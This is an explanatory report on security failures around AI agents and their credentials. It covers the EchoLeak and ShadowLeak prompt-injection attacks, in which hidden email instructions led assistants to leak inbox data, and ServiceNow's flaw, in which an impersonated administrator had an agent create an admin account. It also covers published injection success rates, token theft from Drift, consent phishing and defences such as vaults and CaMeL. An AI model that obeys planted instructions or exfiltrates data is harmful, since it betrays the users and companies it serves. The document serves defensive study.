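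Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both assessments, an attacker needed no account. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June, the day Aim Security released its research.

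Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI product in commercial use. Researchers showed that the attack worked, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft was well placed to look for such evidence because its own servers relayed the data. Customers would have had difficulty detecting the attack, since it hid its source and the most they would have noticed was a missing picture.

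ShadowLeak, another demonstration rather than an attack on a real victim, made the leak harder to detect. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that carries out long searches, while the agent was connected to a Gmail account and the web. The researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address with that information attached. In EchoLeak, the employee's own software made the first request, so a company that monitored its staff's computers had some chance of noticing. Deep Research made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer might have no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

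### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It was the largest real theft in which a company's own AI tool played a part, though it may not have involved prompt injection. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published an initial report on 3 November.

The attackers had started in June. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its currency, clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer worked with.

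In September they posed as a company that did not exist and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The interviewers then had him download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that his security tools did not detect.

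On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool, from the second engineer's computer, to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. One colleague was the engineer from June, whose replacement computer held a token that let its user install new programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers logged in to the other colleague's machine, used the stolen credentials to install their own program, and ran it against the service that approves transfers. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. Binance and others later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

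Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but neither Muncaster nor Constantin reports what the tool did or how the attackers misused it, and neither calls it prompt injection. The attackers may have planted text for the tool to read. Or, if the tool already had access to the machines of the second engineer's colleagues, they may have used it just as he could. That would be impersonation through his computer and login. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and the controls on who can use it. This suggests that access was part of the problem, but a company would probably do the same after any serious breach.

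Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element in the attack was the victim's AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said that none of the other steps (a doctored programming tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission) needed an AI model.

Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, though less of one in this claim. The claim fits what Binance has disclosed, but the attackers may not have needed the tool. They already controlled a computer inside the company and might have reached the two colleagues by some older method. Nobody can judge how much the tool mattered until Binance explains what the tool could do.

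### Keeping the key away from the model

An attacker who gains control of an agent can exploit its credentials in two ways. The attacker can get the agent to reveal a credential, then use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. The attacker can also get the agent to misuse a credential without revealing it, as Copilot did with the employee's permission to read files. Software designers have a fairly good defence against the first but a much less complete one against the second.

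A model can reveal a key only if the key has appeared in the text it processes. In Halden's assistant, the surrounding software holds the keys and never passes them to the model, but many people are less careful. Kenney and colleagues describe users who paste a key into a chat and developers who write one into the model's instructions. The key can then end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages, the assistant's long-term memory and code that the model writes. An attacker might use an injected instruction to retrieve it from any of these places.

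Their remedy is a vault, a separate store that holds the keys. The agent receives a list of names, such as "GitHub connector", but no keys. To use a connector, the agent's code sends an ordinary request to that service. The request passes through software that the agent does not control, which checks the destination and adds a key only if the request is going to the service that key is for.

Kenney and colleagues tested such a vault, made by their own employer, Corvic AI, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the isolated environment where the company's agents work and had it search the places where keys usually turn up. In one experiment the code could use a connector to GitHub, which hosts software code, and in the other a connector to an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each check in advance. They also included a call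 that should succeed, because an environment with no network connection would have passed every test for leaks.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. The GitHub call worked, although the calling code contained no key. The researchers found no key in any of the environment's 20 settings or in the 12 file locations they examined. They sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. When the code called OpenAI's service while the GitHub connector was attached, the service replied that the request had no credentials, so the vault had not sent it GitHub's key.

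The other connector failed. The vault put the key in a header, and the data service refused the request because it expects the key in the web address. No key leaked. The researchers classed this as a functional fault and left it out of the 16 security results, which do include the working GitHub call. The total therefore looks slightly better than the product's performance across both connectors.

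Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen checks of one product by its makers, with no repeated trials, cannot establish how well vaults work in general. The checks also left out several ways of tricking the vault, including redirects, in which an approved site passes the request on to another address. More importantly, the checks did not include any attacks. The code looked for keys in a fixed list of places, and the researchers did not use injected text to steer a model into finding one. They say the most valuable next step is a test against a standard set of injection attacks.

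Even a perfect vault would do little to reduce the second harm. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, up to a maximum of 25, before and after adding a vault. They lowered the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12 and a connector with too much power from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, not measurements, but the order makes sense because an agent that can use a token to delete files can do so without seeing the token. A vault would not have helped against EchoLeak, in which Copilot revealed no credentials.

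### How often injection still works

One defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. AI companies test this and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The tests have become harder and more numerous, and some now use a second AI model as the attacker.

OpenAI updated its prompt-injection test results for the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 3 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For the direct test, OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained for the purpose, and Sol failed on about 0.05% of them. In the indirect tests, where the instructions arrived through a tool, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

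Indirect attacks therefore succeeded about 75 times as often against Sol as direct ones. The two tests probably differ in other ways, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap that large is a problem for workplace assistants, which work mostly on text that arrives through tools. A model can learn to distrust a user who demands that it break its rules, but it is harder for it to distrust an email it has been told to read and use.

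These percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a company will suffer a breach. A company's risk could be lower if it has filters and approval steps that the tests leave out, or higher because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 18 emails. At 0.05%, it would take almost 1,400 emails.

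However, attempts are not fully independent. A model that resists one email will probably resist a slightly reworded copy, and an email that works once may work nearly every time, as the one in ShadowLeak did. An average of 3.77% could describe a model that is slightly vulnerable to every attack, or one that resists almost all attacks but reliably fails against a few. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those few attacks before the company does can use it against every customer with the same assistant.

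Anthropic's figures come from a different test. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does, succeeded against a coding agent 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. The test allowed 200 attempts in each scenario. Despite the fivefold improvement on this test, Anthropic described the new generation in its own summary as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attacks on agents.

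The two companies' results cannot be ranked against each other because the attackers, tasks and number of tries differ. A coding agent's score also does not apply to an assistant that sorts mail. Newer models may do better. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

### Limiting what a stranger's text can set off

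Attackers can send emails at almost no cost, so even a low success rate may be too high for an assistant that can reach a customer database. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and try to limit the damage when it does.

The bluntest method is to keep outsiders' text away from private data. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. If the prompt contains no outside email, an outsider cannot plant instructions by email. But customers and suppliers are outsiders too, and Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot might then miss relevant information. Ines's job is largely to answer customers, so an assistant that ignored external mail would be nearly useless to her.

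Another method is to control where data can go. Kenney and colleagues recommend a list of approved destinations, and human approval before an agent transfers money, deletes something, publishes anything outside the company or exports data in bulk. Such a list can fail, as it did in EchoLeak, where the stolen text left through an approved Microsoft address that would forward requests anywhere. Human approval is harder to get around, but it takes someone's time, and nobody is there to give it when Halden's assistant sorts the mail at six in the morning.

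*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious system called CaMeL. It plans the steps and the flow of data between them from the trusted user's request alone, so text from an email can supply information for a step but cannot add one. According to Kenney and colleagues, CaMeL then enforces rules each time the agent calls a tool.

Suppose Ines asks the assistant to send last week's quote to the address in a customer's latest email. The system can derive the whole plan from her request: find the email, take an address from it, find the quote, and send the quote to that address. It reads the email only after making this plan. If the email also contains an instruction to search the customer table, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the email's text can only supply the address.

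The attacker might still fill that slot. If the email gives a false address, the plan runs as intended and sends the quote to the wrong person. The rules on tool calls are meant to prevent this. The system can track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, then check whether the recipient is allowed before sending the quote. These permissions resemble the capabilities that Hardy wanted for the compiler. They move part of the decision from the model to ordinary code, which applies a rule the same way however persuasive the email is.

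The protection makes the assistant less useful for some tasks than for others. Sending a quote works well because Ines said what she wanted, but the morning sort does not. For that task, she has asked the assistant to read the overnight mail and do whatever each message requires, and no one can write that plan before reading the messages. Halden could let the assistant use the text of a message to choose from a short list of safe actions, such as filing it or drafting a reply for Ines to check. It could have the assistant stop and wait for her whenever a message calls for anything else. Either way, some of the work that she bought the assistant to do overnight would still be unfinished when she arrived.

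Someone also has to write the rules. A rule that allows quotes only to existing customers would block a new customer's first quote, but relaxing it to include new customers would also allow quotes to an attacker posing as one.

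## From August 2025: stolen integration tokens and forged identities

A rule about who may receive a quote or give an assistant orders works only if the system can correctly identify who it is dealing with. In several cases since August 2025, that identification failed. In some, thieves used genuine tokens that companies had given to a supplier. In others, mostly demonstrations by researchers, a system or a person accepted a false claim about who was calling.

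### The theft from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to the systems where they track their dealings with customers, including Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records. To connect Drift to Salesforce, a company grants it an OAuth access token and a refresh token for the company's Salesforce system, much as Ines granted Halden's assistant tokens for her mailbox.

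The intruder reached those tokens through Salesloft. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. When Salesloft published this account in September, it did not explain how the intruder got into GitHub, how they moved from it to Amazon's cloud, or why the tokens were stored where they were. A cloud key left in the downloaded code would be an obvious explanation for the move, but Salesloft had not said that there was one.

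Google calls the intruder UNC6395. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. With a valid token, the intruder could query a customer's Salesforce system as if they were Drift. Google published one sequence of queries in which the intruder counted the customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases before retrieving records.

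Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that had used Drift on its website, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare's support system was organised and how many requests it would accept, then stayed away for almost 48 hours. On 17 August they logged in from a new address at 11:11:23, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job at 11:15:42. Cloudflare reconstructed the visit from other logs.

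*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes an even faster attack on a customer of the security company Darktrace. On 18 August, the login, queries, bulk export and deletion all happened within a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm.

The thief then searched the stolen records for more credentials. Larsen and colleagues list passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud, and tokens for Snowflake, which hosts large databases. They concluded that collecting such credentials was the campaign's main purpose. Support cases are a good place to look because customers often paste in logs and settings, which sometimes include a key. Cloudflare searched the text stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

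The intruder may have been searching other companies' records in the same way. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but the test failed. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests it may have come from an earlier Drift victim.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This ended the thief's access through those tokens, but the thief had taken Cloudflare's support cases three days earlier. Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August.

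Salesloft at first told customers that the breach affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August. The intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

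### How many companies

Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, the figure most often cited for the breach. Google did not include the figure in its own post, and Salesforce referred at the time to "a small number of customers".

Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the attackers compromised the Salesforce systems of over 700 organisations, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also reports more than 700 compromised. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* places Okta, which sells login and identity software, among the more than 700 Drift customers that the thief targeted. Okta kept the thief out, which is a reason to doubt that more than 700 were compromised.

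By the time of that article, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attacks had involved them in some way. Many others may have had no duty or wish to say so. The number of companies that lost data is therefore probably well above 40 but below the total that Google was counting. Cloudflare and CyberScoop both put the number in the hundreds.

No published account describes an attack on Drift's language model. The thief took the tokens from the vendor's systems and did not need to mislead the chatbot or get it to reveal anything. The theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been a tool for booking meetings. Making the model resist every injected instruction, or hiding the tokens from it, would not have prevented the theft.

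The breach still matters for AI systems because a workplace assistant is more useful when it can reach more systems. A company that buys an assistant from a supplier gives the supplier a token for each connection, which the supplier has to store.

### Why multi-factor login never came into play

The attackers could use the stolen tokens without going through multi-factor login. Konthalapally writes that the tokens let them bypass it completely, but "bypass" suggests that they got around a check, and there was none at that point. As with Ines's mailbox, any second factor applied only when someone first approved the connection, so requiring a security key from every employee would not have slowed the attackers.

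A service can still check other details of a request that carries a token, such as the network address it came from. Okta had configured its Salesforce system to accept requests only from certain addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the thief tried to use a stolen Drift token from an address outside that range, and Salesforce refused the request. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that the company saw only a short burst of attempts. He suspected that a single script was working through all the victims and moved on when a token failed.

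Zscaler, another security company, had no such restriction. It had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Before then, the thief used the token to take customers' names, business email addresses and phone numbers, details of their purchases, and the text of some support cases.

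Okta has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible, and Zscaler drew the same lesson about addresses. The restriction takes work to set up because the customer has to find out which addresses each supplier calls from. Drift had published its addresses before the attack. The service receiving the calls also has to offer the setting, and many do not.

An address check can also fail in a case like this one. The intruder had been inside Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, and if they had sent their queries from there, they might have come from an approved address and passed. Bradbury would prefer tokens that work only for the program that received them, so that a copy is useless on another machine.

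### One supplier's tokens, hundreds of customers

Each Drift customer had its own Salesforce system, with its own users and passwords, so an attacker targeting several hundred of them separately would have had to find a way into each one. But Drift held a working token for every customer because it needed to act for them at any hour. An intruder who reached those tokens could use them from any location the customer had not blocked.

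Customers could do little to judge this risk in advance. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, said he did not know how Salesloft stored its tokens, only that it had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably those of hundreds of other companies. Security expertise did not protect customers either, as more than 20 of the companies that came forward sell security products.

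The requests were also difficult to tell from normal traffic because they came through Drift's own connection and were for the kind of record that Drift was allowed to read. A company could detect them by their unfamiliar addresses and unusually large exports, but only if it was watching for these, and in some cases it would have had about a minute to act.

From late October 2025, thieves repeated the method with Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers. They stole tokens from Gainsight and used them against its clients' Salesforce systems. Okta, which also used Gainsight and again escaped, says more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed.

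In June 2026 an intruder broke into Klue, which collects information about its clients' competitors. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reports that the intruder used an old credential that still worked, took the tokens connecting Klue to its clients' systems, and copied data from the clients' Salesforce accounts. At least five security companies were among the victims. One of them, ReliaQuest, noticed the activity first and alerted Klue, which dates its own discovery to 12 June. A week later a new extortion group called Icarus claimed the theft, then gave Klue's clients until 22 June to respond before it released their data.

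It is less clear whether the same people were behind these thefts. In August 2025, a Google analyst said no compelling evidence linked the Drift intruder to any other group. Microsoft (2026), reviewing the year to mid-2026, included the theft through Salesloft in a series of campaigns whose methods resemble those of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data for money. Similar methods do not prove that the same people were responsible, particularly because many companies had by then published accounts of how the first theft worked.

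### Acting as anyone with an email address

The Drift attack depended on stolen tokens. A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to handle requests for IT help and other internal services, would have let an attacker impersonate a particular employee without stealing anything from that employee or the company. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw and reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. It became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in a shared catalogue of software flaws.

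Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from other programs such as Slack. For example, an employee might type a request for a new laptop into Slack, which passes it to ServiceNow. Before acting on the request, ServiceNow has to check whether it came from a trusted program and identify the employee who sent it.

For the first decision, the program presents a fixed secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow had recently added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own agents, and it shipped these with the same secret for every customer. Anyone who learned the secret from one customer's system could use it on another's. The secret alone gained an attacker little, because ServiceNow still treated the caller as an outsider with no account.

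ServiceNow's second decision was to match outside users to employee accounts automatically. To make the match, the new connections required only an email address. If the address belonged to an employee, ServiceNow treated everything that followed as coming from that employee, without requiring a password or second factor. This would be reasonable if the program sending the message had already checked who its user was. But ServiceNow trusted any program that had the shared secret and accepted whatever user identity it supplied. An attacker who held the secret could therefore impersonate the program and name any user.

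Even then, the older chatbot would have limited the harm, since it could follow only fixed procedures written in advance. Costello showed that an attacker could message IT support staff in an administrator's name, but the reply would go to an address the attacker did not control.

The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found that the same route could start an agent directly, even one not available through any chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had permission to run it. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create a record in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. To demonstrate the attack, Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account and give it administrator rights. He then set the account's password through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in.

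The agent asked the user to confirm each change before making it. But it treated Costello as the administrator, so he approved the changes by sending another message in the administrator's name, without seeing the agent's questions. Human approval works as a safeguard only if the attacker cannot give it, for example when the system sends the request to the real administrator's phone.

This also differed from prompt injection, in which an agent treats a stranger's text as its user's instructions. Here, the agent received instructions in its user's name and followed them, as designed. Better training against planted instructions would not have helped, because the request appeared to come from the user. The agent was another confused deputy, but the error occurred earlier, when ServiceNow accepted the email address.

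### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

On 30 October 2025, a week after the report, ServiceNow repaired the systems it hosts for customers. It changed the shared credentials and removed the example agent, according to Costello. Customers who run the software on their own computers had to install an update themselves.

Costello warned that this closed the route he had found but left the underlying design in place. A company can still build its own powerful agent, or its own connection that trusts an email address. He recommends requiring a second factor when ServiceNow first links an outside user to an account, which would have stopped him at the impersonation stage even with the shared secret. ServiceNow supports this, but a company has to change a setting and also make sure the script that links the accounts carries out the check.

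The only direct evidence on exploitation appears to be an entry in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), where the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 14 January 2026. That was two days after the flaw became public, too early to cover anyone who learned of it from the disclosure and then attacked a company that had not updated. Attacks before the repair could also have been hard to find, because the system would have treated the attacker's actions as those of a real employee.

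The same record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company announced a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents in the same article, and there is no agreed way to rank such flaws. The demonstration does support the narrower claim that a weakness of little use against a simple chatbot gave full control of the platform once an agent was attached.

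### A real token for a false application

An attacker can also mislead the person who approves access instead of attacking the service, as in the false invitation to Ines to reconnect her mailbox. This is called consent phishing. The attacker's weak point is usually the link, since a careful employee may not trust an unfamiliar web address.

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (October 2025) showed how attackers could use Microsoft's own AI service, Copilot Studio, to create a more convincing phishing link. Copilot Studio lets customers build chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents, and publish them on a demonstration page. The page has a Microsoft address and looks much like the company's other Copilot products, even if the agent on it belongs to an attacker.

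A visitor to such a page sees a "Login" button. The agent's builder chooses where the button leads, and in Datadog's demonstration it led to Microsoft's consent page for an application that the researchers controlled. If the visitor clicked "Accept", Microsoft displayed a short numeric code, which the visitor typed into the chat to finish logging in, just as they would with a legitimate agent. The agent then received the visitor's token, and a step the researchers had added sent a copy to their server.

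The visitor could keep chatting as normal. Copilot Studio sent the token to the attacker's server from Microsoft's network, so an employer checking the web traffic from the visitor's computer would see only Microsoft addresses. The ShadowLeak theft had been hidden in a similar way, with the data sent from OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft had already made consent phishing harder. Since 2020 it had let companies stop employees from approving unverified applications from outside. In July 2025 it changed the default settings so that ordinary users could no longer grant an application access to files and shared sites on their own. When Datadog published its report, users could still let an application from inside their organisation read and send their mail, and read their chats and calendars. An attacker would need an account in the target company to register such an application, but by default any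 member's account was enough. Microsoft had announced a further change for late October that would close the remaining gaps on Datadog's list, except for access to OneNote notes.

These defaults do not apply to the administrators who manage applications. These administrators can approve almost anything, including applications from outside the company, so an attacker without a company account could target them. They can also grant much broader permissions than ordinary employees can.

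Datadog described a demonstration and reported no victims. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls it a campaign, which would mean attackers were using the method, but nothing in Datadog's report supports that. The article also says Microsoft had confirmed plans to address the method.

Microsoft's 2026 review found that attackers had used consent phishing over the previous year to get into customers' systems. They phoned employees, instead of using a chatbot, and tried to talk them into approving a connection. Phoning took more effort per victim than publishing a page, but a persuasive voice, like a Microsoft address, may make the request seem to come from a source the employee trusts.

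Companies can watch for the method by checking logs for new consents and changes to agents' login steps, but those logs have not always been complete. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to record some changes to how agents were shared, published and protected by a login. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but logging later became unreliable again for two of the four event types Datadog had reported, and it was still unreliable in March 2026.

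### A scanner posing as AI companies' crawlers

Visitors can also give a website a false name. AI companies run crawlers, programs that fetch web pages to train models or answer questions. Many sites want to admit them but block other automated visitors. Each crawler identifies itself by name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic or GrokBot for xAI.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes a scanner that borrowed these names. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, runs a small set of honeypots, or decoy servers, with a colleague. They had placed files on the servers that appeared to contain credentials for Amazon's cloud. The credentials could do nothing useful, but any attempt to use one raised an alarm and left a record.

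Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud took part in the thefts. On each run, the scanner used between 43 and 473 names, taken from both AI crawlers and outdated web browsers. It requested files from the decoys in which developers often keep keys, including files where popular AI coding tools store them. The post reports a total of 53 stolen credentials in its summary but 52 in its text.

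On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 of them. Within ten seconds it made 19 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service, all to the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. On 3 September a machine in Brussels made one such call ten seconds after another theft. Amazon refused every call because the decoy account had a rule that denied all requests.

The post gives details of attempts to use stolen credentials on Bedrock after only these two thefts, although its summary can be read to mean that the scanner tried all 53 credentials there at that speed. On 3 September, other machines, which the author attributes to a separate operation, used stolen decoys to check the account's limits for sending email and text messages. The author could not tell whether the six Google machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool. The record of the theft by the Brussels machine is incomplete because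 that machine does not appear in the decoy servers' own logs.

Two attempts are enough to show that a thief can test a stolen key before most companies could notice the theft. A company that replaces its keys every night would have been hours too late. The calls used the cheapest model, which suggests that they were tests of the credentials, like those Sysdig recorded in 2024.

The study gives weaker evidence about whether the disguise helped. hrbrmstr believes the scanner used false names to get into sites that admit known crawlers, and to make one scan look like many unrelated visitors. That is a reasonable guess, but the decoys were set up to give their files to anyone who asked, so the scanner might have collected just as many credentials under a single honest name. Nobody measured how often the false names got it into a site that would otherwise have refused it.

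### Why the name proves nothing, and what a signature would add

A crawler gives its name in the user agent, a line of text at the top of its request where it can write anything. The web server can't tell from this line alone whether a request naming GrokBot came from xAI. A site that admits visitors based on the user agent is in much the same position as ServiceNow was when it accepted an email address as proof of identity.

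The network address is better evidence. A program can put a false address on a single message, but the server replies to that address, so anyone who wants to receive a file has to use an address where they can collect it. AI companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use, or a way to look up who an address belongs to. hrbrmstr points out that one lookup would have exposed this scanner, since its requests were labelled as xAI's but came from addresses belonging to Google's cloud.

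Address checks have drawbacks, though. The site has to keep its lists up to date, or it may block a crawler that moves to new addresses. The check also identifies a network rather than a program. If an AI company ran its crawler on a public cloud and a site approved the cloud's whole address range, anyone who rented a machine there would pass. An agent that browses from its user's own computer has no distinctive address.

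Signed requests would tie the name to a cryptographic key. The crawler's operator would keep a private key and publish the matching public key. Before each request, the crawler would use the private key to sign a few details, such as the site it was visiting and the time, and attach the signature. The site would check the signature against the public key. Halden's assistant does something similar when it signs a statement with its service account key. An internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures, defines a format for signing web requests.

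A scanner could still write "GrokBot" at the top of its request, but it could not produce a matching signature without xAI's private key. The check would work from any address, so the operator could move its crawler without warning every site. Someone who intercepted a signed request could not reuse it on another site, because the signature would cover the first site's name. If the first site enforced a short time limit, it would also soon reject copies of the request.

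The site would still have to decide how to handle visitors that do not sign, including many harmless programs while signing remained optional, and would rely on the operator to keep the private key safe. A valid signature would identify the operator that sent the request, but would not show that the page was safe to hand over. Signing would also not protect a file of keys that anyone can download.

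## Why multi-factor login does not fit machine callers, and what has been tried since 2025

The second factor that protects people's logins does little for a program. Security engineers therefore want AI assistants to have something like a signature for web crawlers, which would let a website tie a request to a key that only the crawler's operator holds.

### Two secrets on one machine

Ines's second factor protects her because she keeps the security key apart from her password. A program that has to start by itself usually keeps all its credentials on one machine. Suppose Halden Freight gave its assistant the kind of second factor that phone apps provide, a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds. The app calculates each code from the time and a secret number that it shares with the service. The assistant could do the same calculation and log in with a password and a fresh code at any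 hour. But it would have to be able to read the secret number, which would probably be in a file next to the password, where an intruder who could read one file could also read the other.

The extra secret would still help if a developer published the password by mistake but the secret number stayed on the server, because nobody could log in with the password alone. It would hardly protect against an intruder on the machine, and most of the newer methods have the same limit.

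A company could have an employee approve the second factor whenever its AI assistant logs in. If a ferry company cancels a crossing at 3 a.m. and the assistant has to log in to a booking service to rebook freight, the prompt goes to an employee who is asleep, and the freight misses the next boat. During the day the employee can answer, but if the assistant needs forty approvals, they will probably start approving requests without reading them and may let an attacker's through. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a system that relies on such prompts for risky actions, but accepts that they "invite approval fatigue" and that only user studies can show whether people read them carefully.

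Most companies do what Halden did with Ines's mailbox: a person completes the login once, and the program keeps the resulting token. Anyone who copies that token gets the same access, as happened in the Drift theft. Some login systems record in the token that the user passed a second factor, so that a service can require it. A copied token contains the same record, so the thief also meets that requirement.

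The best widely used login for people is the passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone or laptop creates for one website. The device keeps the private key and signs a fresh challenge from the site with it. The browser, not the user, supplies the site's address, so a signature made on a look-alike site is useless on the real one. Ganesan points out that agents can't use passkeys as they are, because each use needs a human gesture, such as a touch, and a program has no way to enrol. However, a program could perform every step except the gesture.

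### What MCP servers ask for

Most AI tools still rely on much simpler credentials. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study for the security company Astrix (Skverer, 2025), estimated that 88% of open-source MCP servers need a credential. It found that 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth. A personal access token is a string that users generate to let a program act with their access. Like an API key, it tends to last a long time.

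Astrix searched GitHub for projects that looked like MCP servers and found 5,205. It downloaded each project's README, which explains how to install and use the software, and had a language model decide whether the project was a real server and which credentials it needed. About 30% were not real servers, so the percentages probably cover 3,600 to 3,800 projects, although Ganesan and others quote them for all 5,205.

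Skverer doubts that 88% of servers use credentials, because the model was prone to error when deciding whether a server used them. When asked for the type of credential, the model returned "unknown" for 26.4% of servers, some of which may only mention credentials in passing. The main finding, that static credentials are more common than OAuth, would hold even if all of those servers used OAuth, by 53% to about 35%.

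The survey counted projects without weighting them by use, however, so a hobbyist's weekend project counts as much as a server that a thousand companies run. It also left out servers whose code is not public. Astrix sells software for managing such credentials, and released a free tool with the study. The tool fetches a key from a vault when the server starts, so no key sits in a configuration file. As Skverer acknowledges, the key still grants the same access and lasts just as long as before.

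Among servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any program the server launches normally inherits the same settings, including the key.

Skverer traces the habit to the first MCP examples in late 2024, which used personal access tokens for GitHub and a plain username and password for a database. The specification didn't say where to store these credentials. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). But a server can only use OAuth if the service behind it supports it, and many services don't, so their users have to supply an API key.

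### Letting the platform vouch for the program

The newer methods try to remove the stored key altogether. In workload identity, a program gets its credential because the platform it runs on can confirm what it is. ("Workload" is the industry's word for a running program.)

Suppose Halden runs its assistant on a machine that it rents in Google's cloud, and wants the assistant to call Claude without an API key. An administrator first tells Anthropic to trust identity statements signed by Google. The administrator also writes a rule describing which statements to accept, and names the Anthropic service account that a matching program may act as. After that, the assistant gets access in three steps:

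1. It asks the metadata server, an internal address in Google's cloud, for proof of its identity. Google runs the machine and knows which service account Halden attached to it, so it doesn't need a password. It returns a signed statement.
2. The assistant sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature against Google's public key and compares the details with Halden's rule.
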